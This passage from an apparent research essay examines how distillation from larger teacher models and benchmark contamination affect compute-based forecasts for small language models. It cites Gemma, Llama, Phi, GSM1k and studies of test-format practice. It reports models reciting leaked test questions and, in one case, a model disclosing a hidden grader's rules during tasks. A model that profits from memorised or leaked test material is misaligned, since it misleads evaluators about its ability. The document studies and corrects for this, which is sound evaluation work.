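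Google doesn't name the three benchmarks. If their scores rise with compute at the same rate as Llama 2's scores on GSM8K and MMLU, the gain from the teacher is equivalent to training the student with 1.4 to 1.9 times as much compute. But running a 7B teacher for a 2B student raises the total compute to about 2.2 times that of training the student alone, so the advantage disappears once the estimate includes the teacher's compute.

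Google also points out that Gemma 2 2B beat Gemma 1 2B with a third fewer training tokens, and takes this as confirmation that distillation works. The MMLU score rose from 42.3% to 52.2%, but the HumanEval score fell from 22.0% to 20.1%. Gemma 2 2B also had a deeper network and a different attention design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation for models of every size. To save computation, the student learned from a sample of 256 tokens at each position, drawn from a vocabulary of 262,000, with likelier tokens more likely to be sampled. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says only that pre-training was similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests that a teacher was used but gives no figures a forecaster could use.

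The two small Llama models also drew on larger models through pruning. Meta's model card *LLaMA 3.2 1B* describes this step, which cuts parts out of a larger trained model to make a smaller one. The student therefore starts with parameters that already took compute to train, and 6ND doesn't count that compute either. Meta then used probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets to recover the performance lost in pruning.

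Unusually, Meta published how much computing time it used to run the teachers. Generating the probabilities took 86,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 830,000 hours to train the two students. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, so 86,000 hours allow at most 3.1 × 10²³ operations. That is enough for the 70B model to process about 2.2 trillion tokens, or 4.4 trillion at 8-bit precision. Meta trained the students on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the 70B model must have supplied targets for less than half of them.

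Teachers can also help after the main training run. In *Muted Distillation* (2026), a student model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on office tasks while Qwen3.5-397B, from the same Alibaba family, scored each token the student wrote. The student trained for 139 steps on one benchmark and 154 on another, with 16 prompts per step. Its success rate rose from 13.2% to 37.7% on OfficeQA Pro and from 30.9% to 60.3% on SpreadsheetBench, closing nearly two thirds of its gap to the teacher on both. A run this short barely changes the 6ND compute estimate. But the student had not been trained on these tasks when the starting scores were measured, so the gains reflect both the teacher's help and training on the tasks themselves.

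### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple carried out the largest controlled study of the first route. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. Their losses followed

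L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on real text, L_T is the teacher's, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The constants A, B, α, β and γ are fitted and differ from those in the Chinchilla formula. The bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher's loss.

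The factor g describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / d₁L̃_S)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are positive fitted constants. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises. The student improves at first, but eventually the growing difficulty of imitating the teacher outweighs the benefit of the teacher's lower loss. The law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. The teacher's size and training tokens affected the student's loss only through L_T.

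Distillation beats ordinary pretraining under two conditions. The teacher must already exist or have other uses, and the student's compute must stay below a threshold that depends on the student's size. Above the threshold, ordinary training is at least as good, because with enough text it brings a student to the lowest loss its size allows. A distilled student is trained to match the teacher, errors included, no matter how many tokens it sees, so it reaches that loss only if the teacher happens to be ideal for it.

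Busbridge and colleagues found that the threshold rises with student size, and the Chinchilla formula suggests why. Distillation mostly makes up for a shortage of training text, so its advantage should fade once the data term B/D^β is small compared with the size term A/N^α. The number of tokens needed to reach that point grows as N^(α/β), and the compute grows as N^(1 + α/β). Because α and β are about equal, a student twice as large needs roughly four times the compute. This rough argument implies that the smallest models, which are often the most overtrained, lose the advantage first.

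This doesn't fit well with Google's practice. Google used distillation to simulate training on more tokens than were available, in runs of 2 trillion tokens or more. Its published comparison stops at 500 billion, so it doesn't show whether the teacher still helped by the end of a full run. Busbridge and colleagues also stopped their runs at about that length. They mainly measured loss on web text, and distillation may help more on benchmarks. They expect their broad findings to hold for teacher-written text but did not test this.

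When the teacher's training compute is counted, distilling a single student never beats training it directly with the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues argue that this is expected, because otherwise an indirect method would lower the student's loss more than minimizing it directly.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

The rise in g is known as the *capacity gap*. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model. In the model, the target is a sum of many components, and the teacher can represent more of them than the student can. The total strength of the teacher's components is limited. A bigger teacher uses some of that strength on components the student cannot represent, so it reproduces the others more weakly.

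For example, suppose the target has four components of size 1, and the squares of the teacher's components can add up to at most 1.44. A teacher with two components gives each a size of about 0.85. A teacher with four gives each a size of 0.6 and is closer to the target overall. A student that can represent only two components learns each at about 0.85 from the weaker teacher, but at only 0.6 from the stronger one.

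Zhang, Li and colleagues looked for the best teacher size by pruning GPT-2 and Pythia models into students and distilling the originals into them. The best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times the student's size. In a larger experiment, a 3B student scored 22.5% on the reading test DROP with Llama 2 7B as its teacher, but only 18.9% with Llama 2 13B. Busbridge and colleagues regard the fixed ratio as a special case that holds when the teachers are compute-optimal. In their law, the teacher's effect depends on its loss relative to what the student could achieve alone.

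In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) of Princeton trained 24 teachers of four sizes on between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens. They then used each teacher to train a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens, with a mixture of the ordinary loss and the distillation loss. The next table gives the student's relative improvement in accuracy over ordinary training, averaged over 15 benchmarks. Without a teacher, the student averaged 40.1%, so a 4% improvement is about 1.6 percentage points.

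| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 50 billion | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 billion | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The 8B model trained on 300 billion tokens was the strongest teacher by every measure, but it helped less than a 1.7B model trained on the same text did. Many of the differences are small, and benchmark averages are noisy. However, the strongest teachers also helped less when measured by losses on other kinds of text, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

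These results partly conflict with the Apple law. Lu and Liu also found that, whatever the teacher's size, its loss predicted the student's improvement on held-out text from the training collection, but not on benchmarks or other kinds of text. The law may therefore predict a student's loss well but be less reliable for its benchmark scores, which are what most forecasts predict.

The best choice of teacher also depends on how long the student trains. When Google compared a small and a large teacher for Gemma 3, the small one was better in short runs and the large one in long runs. Google suspects that studies favoring small teachers used runs that were too short, because a weak teacher mainly keeps a student from fitting its training text too closely. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that making the teacher stronger stops helping beyond some point,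 even when the student trains on its own output. But the Qwen teacher had about a hundred times as many parameters as its student and still helped a great deal, so the ratio of 2.5 doesn't apply to this later stage of training. A forecaster shouldn't assume that next year's stronger teachers will improve small models in proportion.

### Three compute totals for Gemma 2 9B

Gemma 2 9B is a good case for counting a teacher's compute because Google published the size and token count of its apparent teacher, Gemma 2 27B. The Gemma 2 report mentions the "target distillation from 27B to 9B". The student has 9.2 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens. The teacher has 27.2 billion parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens, without distillation.

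Training the student took 6 × 9.2 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the teacher over the same tokens took 2 × 27.2 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹², which is also about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the teacher took 6 × 27.2 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The share of that last figure to count toward the student is a matter of convention. The table counts one third, because Google also released the 27B model as a product and may have used it to teach the 2B model. The multipliers come from the Llama 2 curve for MMLU, which reaches Gemma 2 9B's score of 71.3% at about 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

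| What the total includes | Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier over Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.4 × 10²³ | 2.2 |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 8.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| Both, plus a third of the teacher's training | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |

Counting all of the teacher's training compute raises the total to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and lowers the multiplier to 0.3. The model is twice or a third as efficient as Llama 2, depending on whether the total includes all of the teacher's training.

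Student compute alone is the right basis for predicting the next small model from a company that already has good teachers. Google will presumably have a teacher for its next Gemma, so the forecast needs only the relation between the student's training compute and its score. The reference models should then be distilled models too. Student compute is also the right measure for estimating how little compute a small group would need to copy an ability once a stronger model is available to learn from.

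A comparison between methods should include the compute used to run the teacher. A developer with a fixed compute budget and an existing teacher has to choose between distilling a model and training it for longer, and running the teacher uses part of that budget. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for several students, only a share of the teacher's compute counts toward each student.

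A forecast of when an ability will first appear has to include all of the teacher's training compute, because nobody can distill an ability that no model has yet. If a 9B model matches last year's 70B model with the help of a 27B teacher, this doesn't mean that distillation could reduce the compute needed to train the largest models by as much.

When the teacher is unnamed, only the first account is exact, but the ratio N_T/3N_S still gives a range for the second. If the teacher of Gemma 3 4B had between 10 and 100 billion parameters, running it took roughly 0.8 to 8 times as much compute as training the student.

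### Is better data a separate cause?

Microsoft credits the Phi scores to data quality. Zhang, Li and colleagues class the pretraining of phi-1 as a form of distillation, and Ruan and colleagues also suspected that the models used to produce the data contributed. Both explanations fit the same facts but lead to different forecasts. The largest models can also benefit if the text is better because of how its makers chose and organized it. But if the text mainly passes on the ability of a stronger model, the gain should fade as the student approaches its teacher, and the largest models will have no stronger model to learn from.

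A teacher's help is easier to count for filtering. GPT-4's ratings guided the choice of code for phi-1, but people had written that code, so the student could learn from it only what was already public. Removing duplicate pages saved compute in experiments by Ardalani and colleagues, and it needs no teacher. Some of the benefit of better data therefore doesn't depend on a teacher.

Text that a model wrote is harder to classify. Supporters of the data explanation can cite two findings, but neither rules out help from a stronger teacher. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, its own teacher, on science and mathematics questions, which simple copying would not explain. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw students overtake weaker teachers, so a student that overtakes its teacher may still have learned from it. Kang and colleagues found that a 70B writer produced no better training text than an 8B one, but every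 writer they tested was larger than the student.

Lu and Liu's results show that a teacher model can improve a student without being more capable than the student. A teacher with the same size and token count as the student, differing only in its random starting point, improved the student's accuracy by 1.5%. A teacher that was smaller and less trained than the student improved it by 1.3%. Full probabilities seem to be a better training target than single tokens, even when they come from a weaker model.

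The Gemma 2 family offers a partial test in the other direction. Google trained the largest model in the family without a teacher and the two smaller models with one, apparently on similar data.

| Model | Teacher | Student compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Multiplier on MMLU | GSM8K | Multiplier on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 3.1 × 10²² | 52.2% | 6.1 | 24.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | yes | 4.4 × 10²³ | 71.3% | 2.2 | 68.6% | 3.6 |
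| Gemma 2 27B | no | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 75.2% | 0.6 | 74.0% | 1.0 |

Only the distilled models beat the Llama 2 trend. The multiplier falls by a factor of about 3.4 on MMLU and 3.5 on GSM8K between the 9B model and the 27B model, which had no teacher. The missing teacher doesn't explain the whole drop, because the multiplier also fell between the 2B and 9B models, which both had one. If it had kept falling at that rate, the teacher would account for a factor of about 1.8 on MMLU and 2.7 on GSM8K. These estimates are rough because the 9B and 27B models both score above the top of the Llama 2 curves, and Google's prompts differ from those behind the curves. Still, the estimates suggest that the data alone would not have put Gemma 2 above the trend.

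Nobody can make the same comparison for Phi, because the teacher's contribution is in the text itself. A clean experiment would vary only the model that writes the text, from one weaker than the student to one far stronger, and keep the topics, instructions, source documents and number of tokens the same. The teacher would be the main cause if the student's score rose with the writing model's ability, but if a model no better than the student produced most of the gain, the main cause would be the form and selection of the text. Human-written textbooks on the same topics would be another useful comparison, since they involve no teacher model.

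Until someone runs such an experiment, a forecaster should count a stronger model's writing as a single cause, even though it is unclear whether to call it training data or distillation. The speed-up of 5 to 10 times that Kang and colleagues measured already includes whatever their 7B rewriting model contributed, so multiplying it by a separate factor for the teacher would count the same help twice. A separate factor is justified when a developer also trains the small model to match a teacher's probabilities, as Google does. Judging by the Gemma 2 comparisons, that factor is roughly 1.4 to 3 in student compute.

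## Testing for leaked questions and practice at the test format

In the data experiments with the largest gains, the training text resembled the test. The model may have seen the actual questions (contamination) or practiced that kind of question (training on the test task). Testing a model on new questions of the same kind can reveal memorized answers, because the model should do worse on them, but it won't reveal practice, which helps on new questions too. To detect practice, a researcher can change the format or give every model the same practice before comparing them.

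*CoEval* (2026) shows how new questions expose memorization. A model with half a billion parameters, trained to memorize 200 public science questions, answered all of them correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%.

### New problems to match GSM8K

The best-known test of this kind is GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems that Zhang and colleagues made to match GSM8K. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Another person then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and Scale discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers dropped 170 more so that the answers would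 be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

A fall in score is evidence of memorization only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from the old set, GSM8K, and 4.36 from the new one, GSM1k. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets, though one, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either. The new problems seem slightly easier, so the drops below may be slight underestimates.

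| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | −5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.2 |
| phi-3-mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | −4.0 |
| phi-3-medium | 87.4% | 85.4% | −2.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.5% | 17.0% | −1.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | −4.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1% | 11.6% | −2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.6% | 24.6% | +1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | −5.4 |
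| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |

Single rows in the table are noisy. The margin of error on phi-2's drop is about 4 points either way, and the drop was only 3.4 points with the researchers' alternative prompt. The table lists the version of phi-3-medium for shorter texts, but the version for longer texts fell by 4.4 points, more than twice as much. The pattern across a whole family is more reliable, and every Phi model the researchers tested did worse on the new problems. The largest models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed almost no drop.

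These drops are small compared with phi-2's lead over the compute trend. Refitting the Llama 2 curve with GSM1k scores lowers phi-2's residual from +51 to +46 points and its compute multiplier from 39 to 29. Phi-1.5's multiplier falls from about 240 to about 190.

Zhang and colleagues make the same point in defense of the models whose scores dropped. A model can have an inflated score and still have most of the ability that the score implies. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, which it cannot have memorized, and came within four points of Llama 2 70B. The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which scored 43.7% on GSM8K and still solved 35.7% of the new problems.

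GSM1k can miss contamination in a strong model. If a model has memorized the old problems but can also solve new ones, its score will hardly drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened with Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a drop. They doubt that Mistral kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. A small drop therefore shows that memorization added little to the score, but not that the training data was clean.

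### Does memorization explain the drops?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorization. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has seen in training, so they measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test set:

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens xᵢ of a problem. Dividing by c, the number of characters in the problem, allows comparisons between problems of different lengths and between models that divide text into tokens differently. They then compared this figure with the size of each model's drop. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the models identically and 0 would mean no relation. This suggests that memorization explains some of the drop, but not most of the variation between models.

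The exceptions suggest other causes. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, 7.2 points, but gave the test set a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. The Llemma models gave the test set a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but the models did about as well on the new problems as on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can also become too closely fitted to a benchmark when its developers collect data similar to the benchmark, or use benchmark scores to choose which saved version of the model to release.

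### Microsoft's checks on phi-1 and Phi-4

A developer can remove suspicious training data and train the model again, which outsiders cannot do. Microsoft did this with phi-1, whose HumanEval score had jumped after training on short Python exercises. It first searched the exercises for runs of 13 words that also appeared in HumanEval. Four HumanEval problems matched, all by coincidence. In one case, both texts explained that the frequency of an integer is the number of times it appears in a list.

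Matching words can miss an exercise that asks for the same program in different terms, so Microsoft also compared the structure of the code and used a small language model to measure similarity in meaning. At the loosest setting, Microsoft removed 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises and retrained its own model on the rest. The next table divides the HumanEval problems by whether the original exercises contained a close match.

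| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Without a close match | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

StarCoder's score is higher here than the 33.6% given earlier because Microsoft used a prompt that suits it better. The retrained phi-1 still beat StarCoder, and Microsoft concluded that contamination did not explain phi-1's performance. But the lead shrank from 9 points to under 4, which is six problems. Even before retraining, phi-1 had no clear lead on problems without a close match. Microsoft tried four settings for what counted as a match, and the two models scored within about two points of each other at every one.

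Phi-1's lead therefore came from problems that resembled its exercises, as one would expect from training on the test task. Phi-1 still matched StarCoder on the other problems with about 1/230 of the training compute, though StarCoder's training also covered dozens of other programming languages.

Microsoft also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and used GPT-4 to grade the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, a gap too small to support Microsoft's description of phi-1's score as significantly higher. Microsoft said that the models ranked in the same order as on HumanEval, but the 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 beat StarCoder on HumanEval, 45% to 34%, and lost to it on the new problems, 45% to 51%. GPT-4 gave partial credit, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but the phi models clearly did worse relative to StarCoder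 on the new problems than on HumanEval.

Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, American school mathematics contests published after Microsoft had finished collecting training data. They ran the model on these tests only after fixing every setting of the final training run. Phi-4's average score over four tests, with 100 attempts at each, was higher than the scores of other models of its size and several much larger ones. Leaked answers to these tests cannot explain the result, and the result makes leakage a less likely explanation for Phi-4's high score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

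The contest result doesn't rule out practice at the format. AMC papers follow a similar pattern each year, and Abdin and colleagues had gathered tens of millions of questions with solutions from websites and other collections. They found that questions written by people helped the model much more than synthetic ones. They removed questions that overlapped with test sets, but that left plenty of similar questions for practice. A mathematics contest also doesn't test for leaks in other subjects. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but scored 56.2% to GPT-4o's 72.4% on an internal Microsoft benchmark, which is made mostly of original prompts and covers different skills.

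### Leaks and fresh tests in 2026

Some recent models recite test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models from Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which were in the prompt.

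Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA in this way. In one case it continued through HumanEval in order and copied a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first place among the four to last, while DeepSeek's fell from 78.0% to 76.5%. This adjustment can be far too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorized. ERNIE's adjusted GSM8K score is 17%, but it might well score much higher on a new set of similar problems, such as GSM1k. The adjustment can also be too lenient, because a model may have learned from a leaked question, or a paraphrase of one, without being able to recite it.

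Leaks can also occur in the later training that turns a base model into an agent. In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, had to harmonize a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers prompted it to list its instructions, it included the ranges of all four voices, which the hidden tests check but the instructions never mention. The model stated hidden rules like these while working on 14% of the tasks, compared with 2% for its predecessor.

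*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated an experiment that changes the requirements of familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original 89 tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Such drops can come from memorization, narrow practice, or changes that made some tasks harder. The GSM1k team used human solvers to check for added difficulty in its own benchmark.

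None of these is a Phi or Gemma model. The closest thing to a fresh test of 2026's small models measures how well they predict new text. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code published in July 2026 and tested 80 models on them. They measured compression rate:

compression rate = 100 × (−log₂ p) / (8 × number of bytes)

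Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The top of the fraction is the number of bits needed to store the text with the model, and the bottom is the number needed without it. A lower rate means the model predicts the text better.

| Model | News | Fiction | Computer science papers | Python | All 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8.0% | 9.9% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
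| Qwen3.5 9B | 8.6% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 8.9% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 7.2% |

Qwen3.5 4B predicts computer science papers and Python code better than Llama 3.1 8B, which has twice as many parameters, but is worse at predicting news and fiction. Neither leaked benchmark questions nor practice at multiple-choice exams can explain its lead on technical text. However, this comparison only considers the models' size, and the smaller model may have made up the difference by training for longer.

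Tan and colleagues found models that compress technical text better tend to score higher on MMLU. A model whose MMLU score is far higher than its compression rate would predict is worth checking for contamination, but it isn't necessarily contaminated. A model trained on textbooks may reason well and still be poor at predicting ordinary web text. Recently published text may also repeat older material, so it isn't guaranteed to be new.

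### The 56-model study

Contamination tests can't detect when a developer prepares a model for exams without using the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested for this by giving every model the same preparation. They divided 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. From about that date, developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to the main training run. Moving the cutoff by two months in either direction didn't change the findings.

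They estimated the newer models' lead at equal compute with the regression

score = r + α × max(0, log C − log C₀) + δ × I + error

where r is the guessing rate and C₀ is the compute at which scores begin to rise above it. After that point, α gives the rise in score as compute grows. I is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so δ is the average lead of the newer models after accounting for compute.

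The estimated lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. On the Llama 2 curves, gaining that many points in the middle of the range takes 1.9 times as much compute for MMLU and 2.4 times as much for GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Each model trained on the material three times, which took a tiny fraction of the compute used in its original training. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and no significant difference between the groups remained on either benchmark.

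They also fine-tuned only the older models, which then gained a lead over their original versions similar to the one the newer models had. A classifier given only compute and GSM8K scores could tell the original older models from the newer ones 74% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53% when it compared the fine-tuned older models with the newer ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Phi-2's multiplier on MMLU was much smaller against Qwen1.5 than against Llama 2, and much of that difference may come from Qwen1.5's extra practice at the test format. Qwen1.5's developers had included instruction data in its main training run, and after equal fine-tuning it followed much the same trend as Llama 2.

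The 56 models included Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen models, but no Phi models. The study shows that practice raised the scores of many models from the same period, but it doesn't measure the effect on phi-2. Phi-2 would be a good candidate for the test because it is a base model with a published token count. A researcher could fine-tune phi-2 and the Llama 2 models on the same data, then recalculate the multiplier.

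### The same questions in another format

Equal fine-tuning alone cannot distinguish the effect of practice at the test format from that of leaked questions, because it might help older models catch up even with newer ones that had trained on the test questions. To tell the two apart, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only how the models answered them.

MMLU lists four options marked A to D, and the model has to choose a letter. For ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators usually show the model the question without the list of options, then count as its answer the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation. On these two benchmarks, newer models had no significant lead at equal compute. Rewriting the same questions in MMLU's format gave the newer models a lead about as large as the one on MMLU. Fine-tuning all the models on multiple-choice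 questions removed this lead.

They also scored MMLU by the probability of each full answer, without showing the options, and the newer models' lead disappeared. If the newer models had simply memorized MMLU's questions and answers, they should have kept some of that lead. They seem to have had more skill at multiple-choice exams but little more knowledge.

This test needs no training, but it applies only where the same question can take two forms. It can't be used on arithmetic problems such as those in GSM8K, which have no list of options to remove. A change of format could also lower a model's score because the model memorized the exact wording and layout of a leaked test, rather than because it lacks practice at the new format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' ARC and HellaSwag results are harder to explain this way, because newer models gained a lead in a format those benchmarks don't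 normally use.

Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent practice at its format. GPQA's creators restrict access to its questions to keep them out of training data, but newer models still scored significantly higher on it than older models trained with the same compute. This lead disappeared after both groups received the same fine-tuning.

### Training data chosen to match a benchmark

Developers can also prepare a model for a test by choosing which ordinary web pages to train it on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured the effect of doing this. The researchers took sample questions from ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, and ranked 10 million web pages by their similarity to any single question. They used the ranking to train a small classifier, which selected the highest-scoring tenth of a much larger collection. Even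 the top pages were only moderately similar to the questions.

They trained more than 500 models on data chosen in this and other ways. On the ten benchmarks, the matched data gave a compute multiplier of 1.8 to 2.8 over strong existing filters and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The gain didn't depend on using the test questions to choose the data. Pages chosen to match the benchmarks' training questions gave an average score of 62.3%, and pages chosen to match the test questions gave 62.4%.

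This kind of preparation would pass most checks for contamination, because the data contains neither the test questions nor imitations of them. Testing the model on benchmarks that the developer did not target can reveal it. In a comparison of 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the model trained on matched data came first on the ten target benchmarks, with 66.5% against 64.8% for the model trained with the best existing filter. On 39 other benchmarks it scored 44.2%, two points behind the model trained with that filter. The effect was stronger when the data was matched to a single benchmark. Models trained on pages similar to HellaSwag questions did best on HellaSwag but scored 28.7% on MMLU, barely above guessing.

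*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that most data filtering already matches data to target tasks indirectly. Developers try several filters, test the resulting models on standard benchmarks and keep the filter with the best scores. Microsoft chose Phi-4's data mixture partly by its average score on eight benchmarks. The multiplier of 2 to 10 estimated earlier for carefully made data probably includes some of this effect, so adding a separate factor for it would count it twice.

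### Adjusting for practice with reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning every model requires suitable training questions, and the choice of questions affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning collections. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

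They proposed reinforcement learning instead, in which a model writes answers and a program rewards the good ones. The model first practices on a single question with a known answer to learn the expected form. It then works on the benchmark's own questions without an answer key. It writes 32 answers to each question, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. Using a different starting question changed the MATH500 score by less than one point.

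Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and to versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned 7B models beat their base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared after every model had gone through the same procedure. The procedure also raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH500 from 0.6% to 40.5%, so its original score had reflected unfamiliarity with the task much more than a lack of mathematical ability.

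The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept a consistent lead after the adjustment. They had trained on written reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel take the lead as a sign that learning from a stronger model can give a model more than familiarity with the task. It also shows that the adjustment doesn't make all models equal.

The original scores came from different groups' papers, so differences in prompts may account for part of the 27-point gap. The procedure also trains the model on the test questions. To check whether this inflated the results, the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where the scores were almost the same. The method rewards the most common answer, so it doesn't suit programming tasks, where two correct programs can look completely different. It therefore can't show how much practice contributed to phi-1's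 and phi-2's HumanEval scores.

### Whether equal practice removes real ability

Training every model on the same practice problems before a test may remove real differences in ability as well as differences in familiarity with the format. Suppose one developer has taught its model arithmetic from excellent textbooks, and a researcher then trains every model on 600,000 arithmetic problems. The other models learn the skills the first model already had, and its advantage disappears.

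This objection is weaker for MMLU than for GSM8K. Wang and Heckel point out that the training questions for MMLU are mostly reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge in many subjects. A model could learn from such questions how to choose among four options, but not much law or chemistry, so the older models probably caught up because they had learned the format. The mathematics training material, however, includes variations on GSM8K's own training problems, with solutions written by GPT-3.5. Training on these solutions is a form of distillation, and a model can learn methods from them as well as format. The disappearance of the 19-point lead on GSM8K is therefore weaker evidence that the lead had been superficial.

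On harder benchmarks, the newer models kept a statistically significant lead after the same fine-tuning, though it shrank by 19% on MMLU-Pro and by a third on the hardest MATH problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice material didn't suit these tests well enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But the newer models may also have had a real advantage that easier tests did not show.

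A defender of small models can also reply that practice is a legitimate way to acquire an ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept this. They compare practice to high-altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a standard way to prepare.

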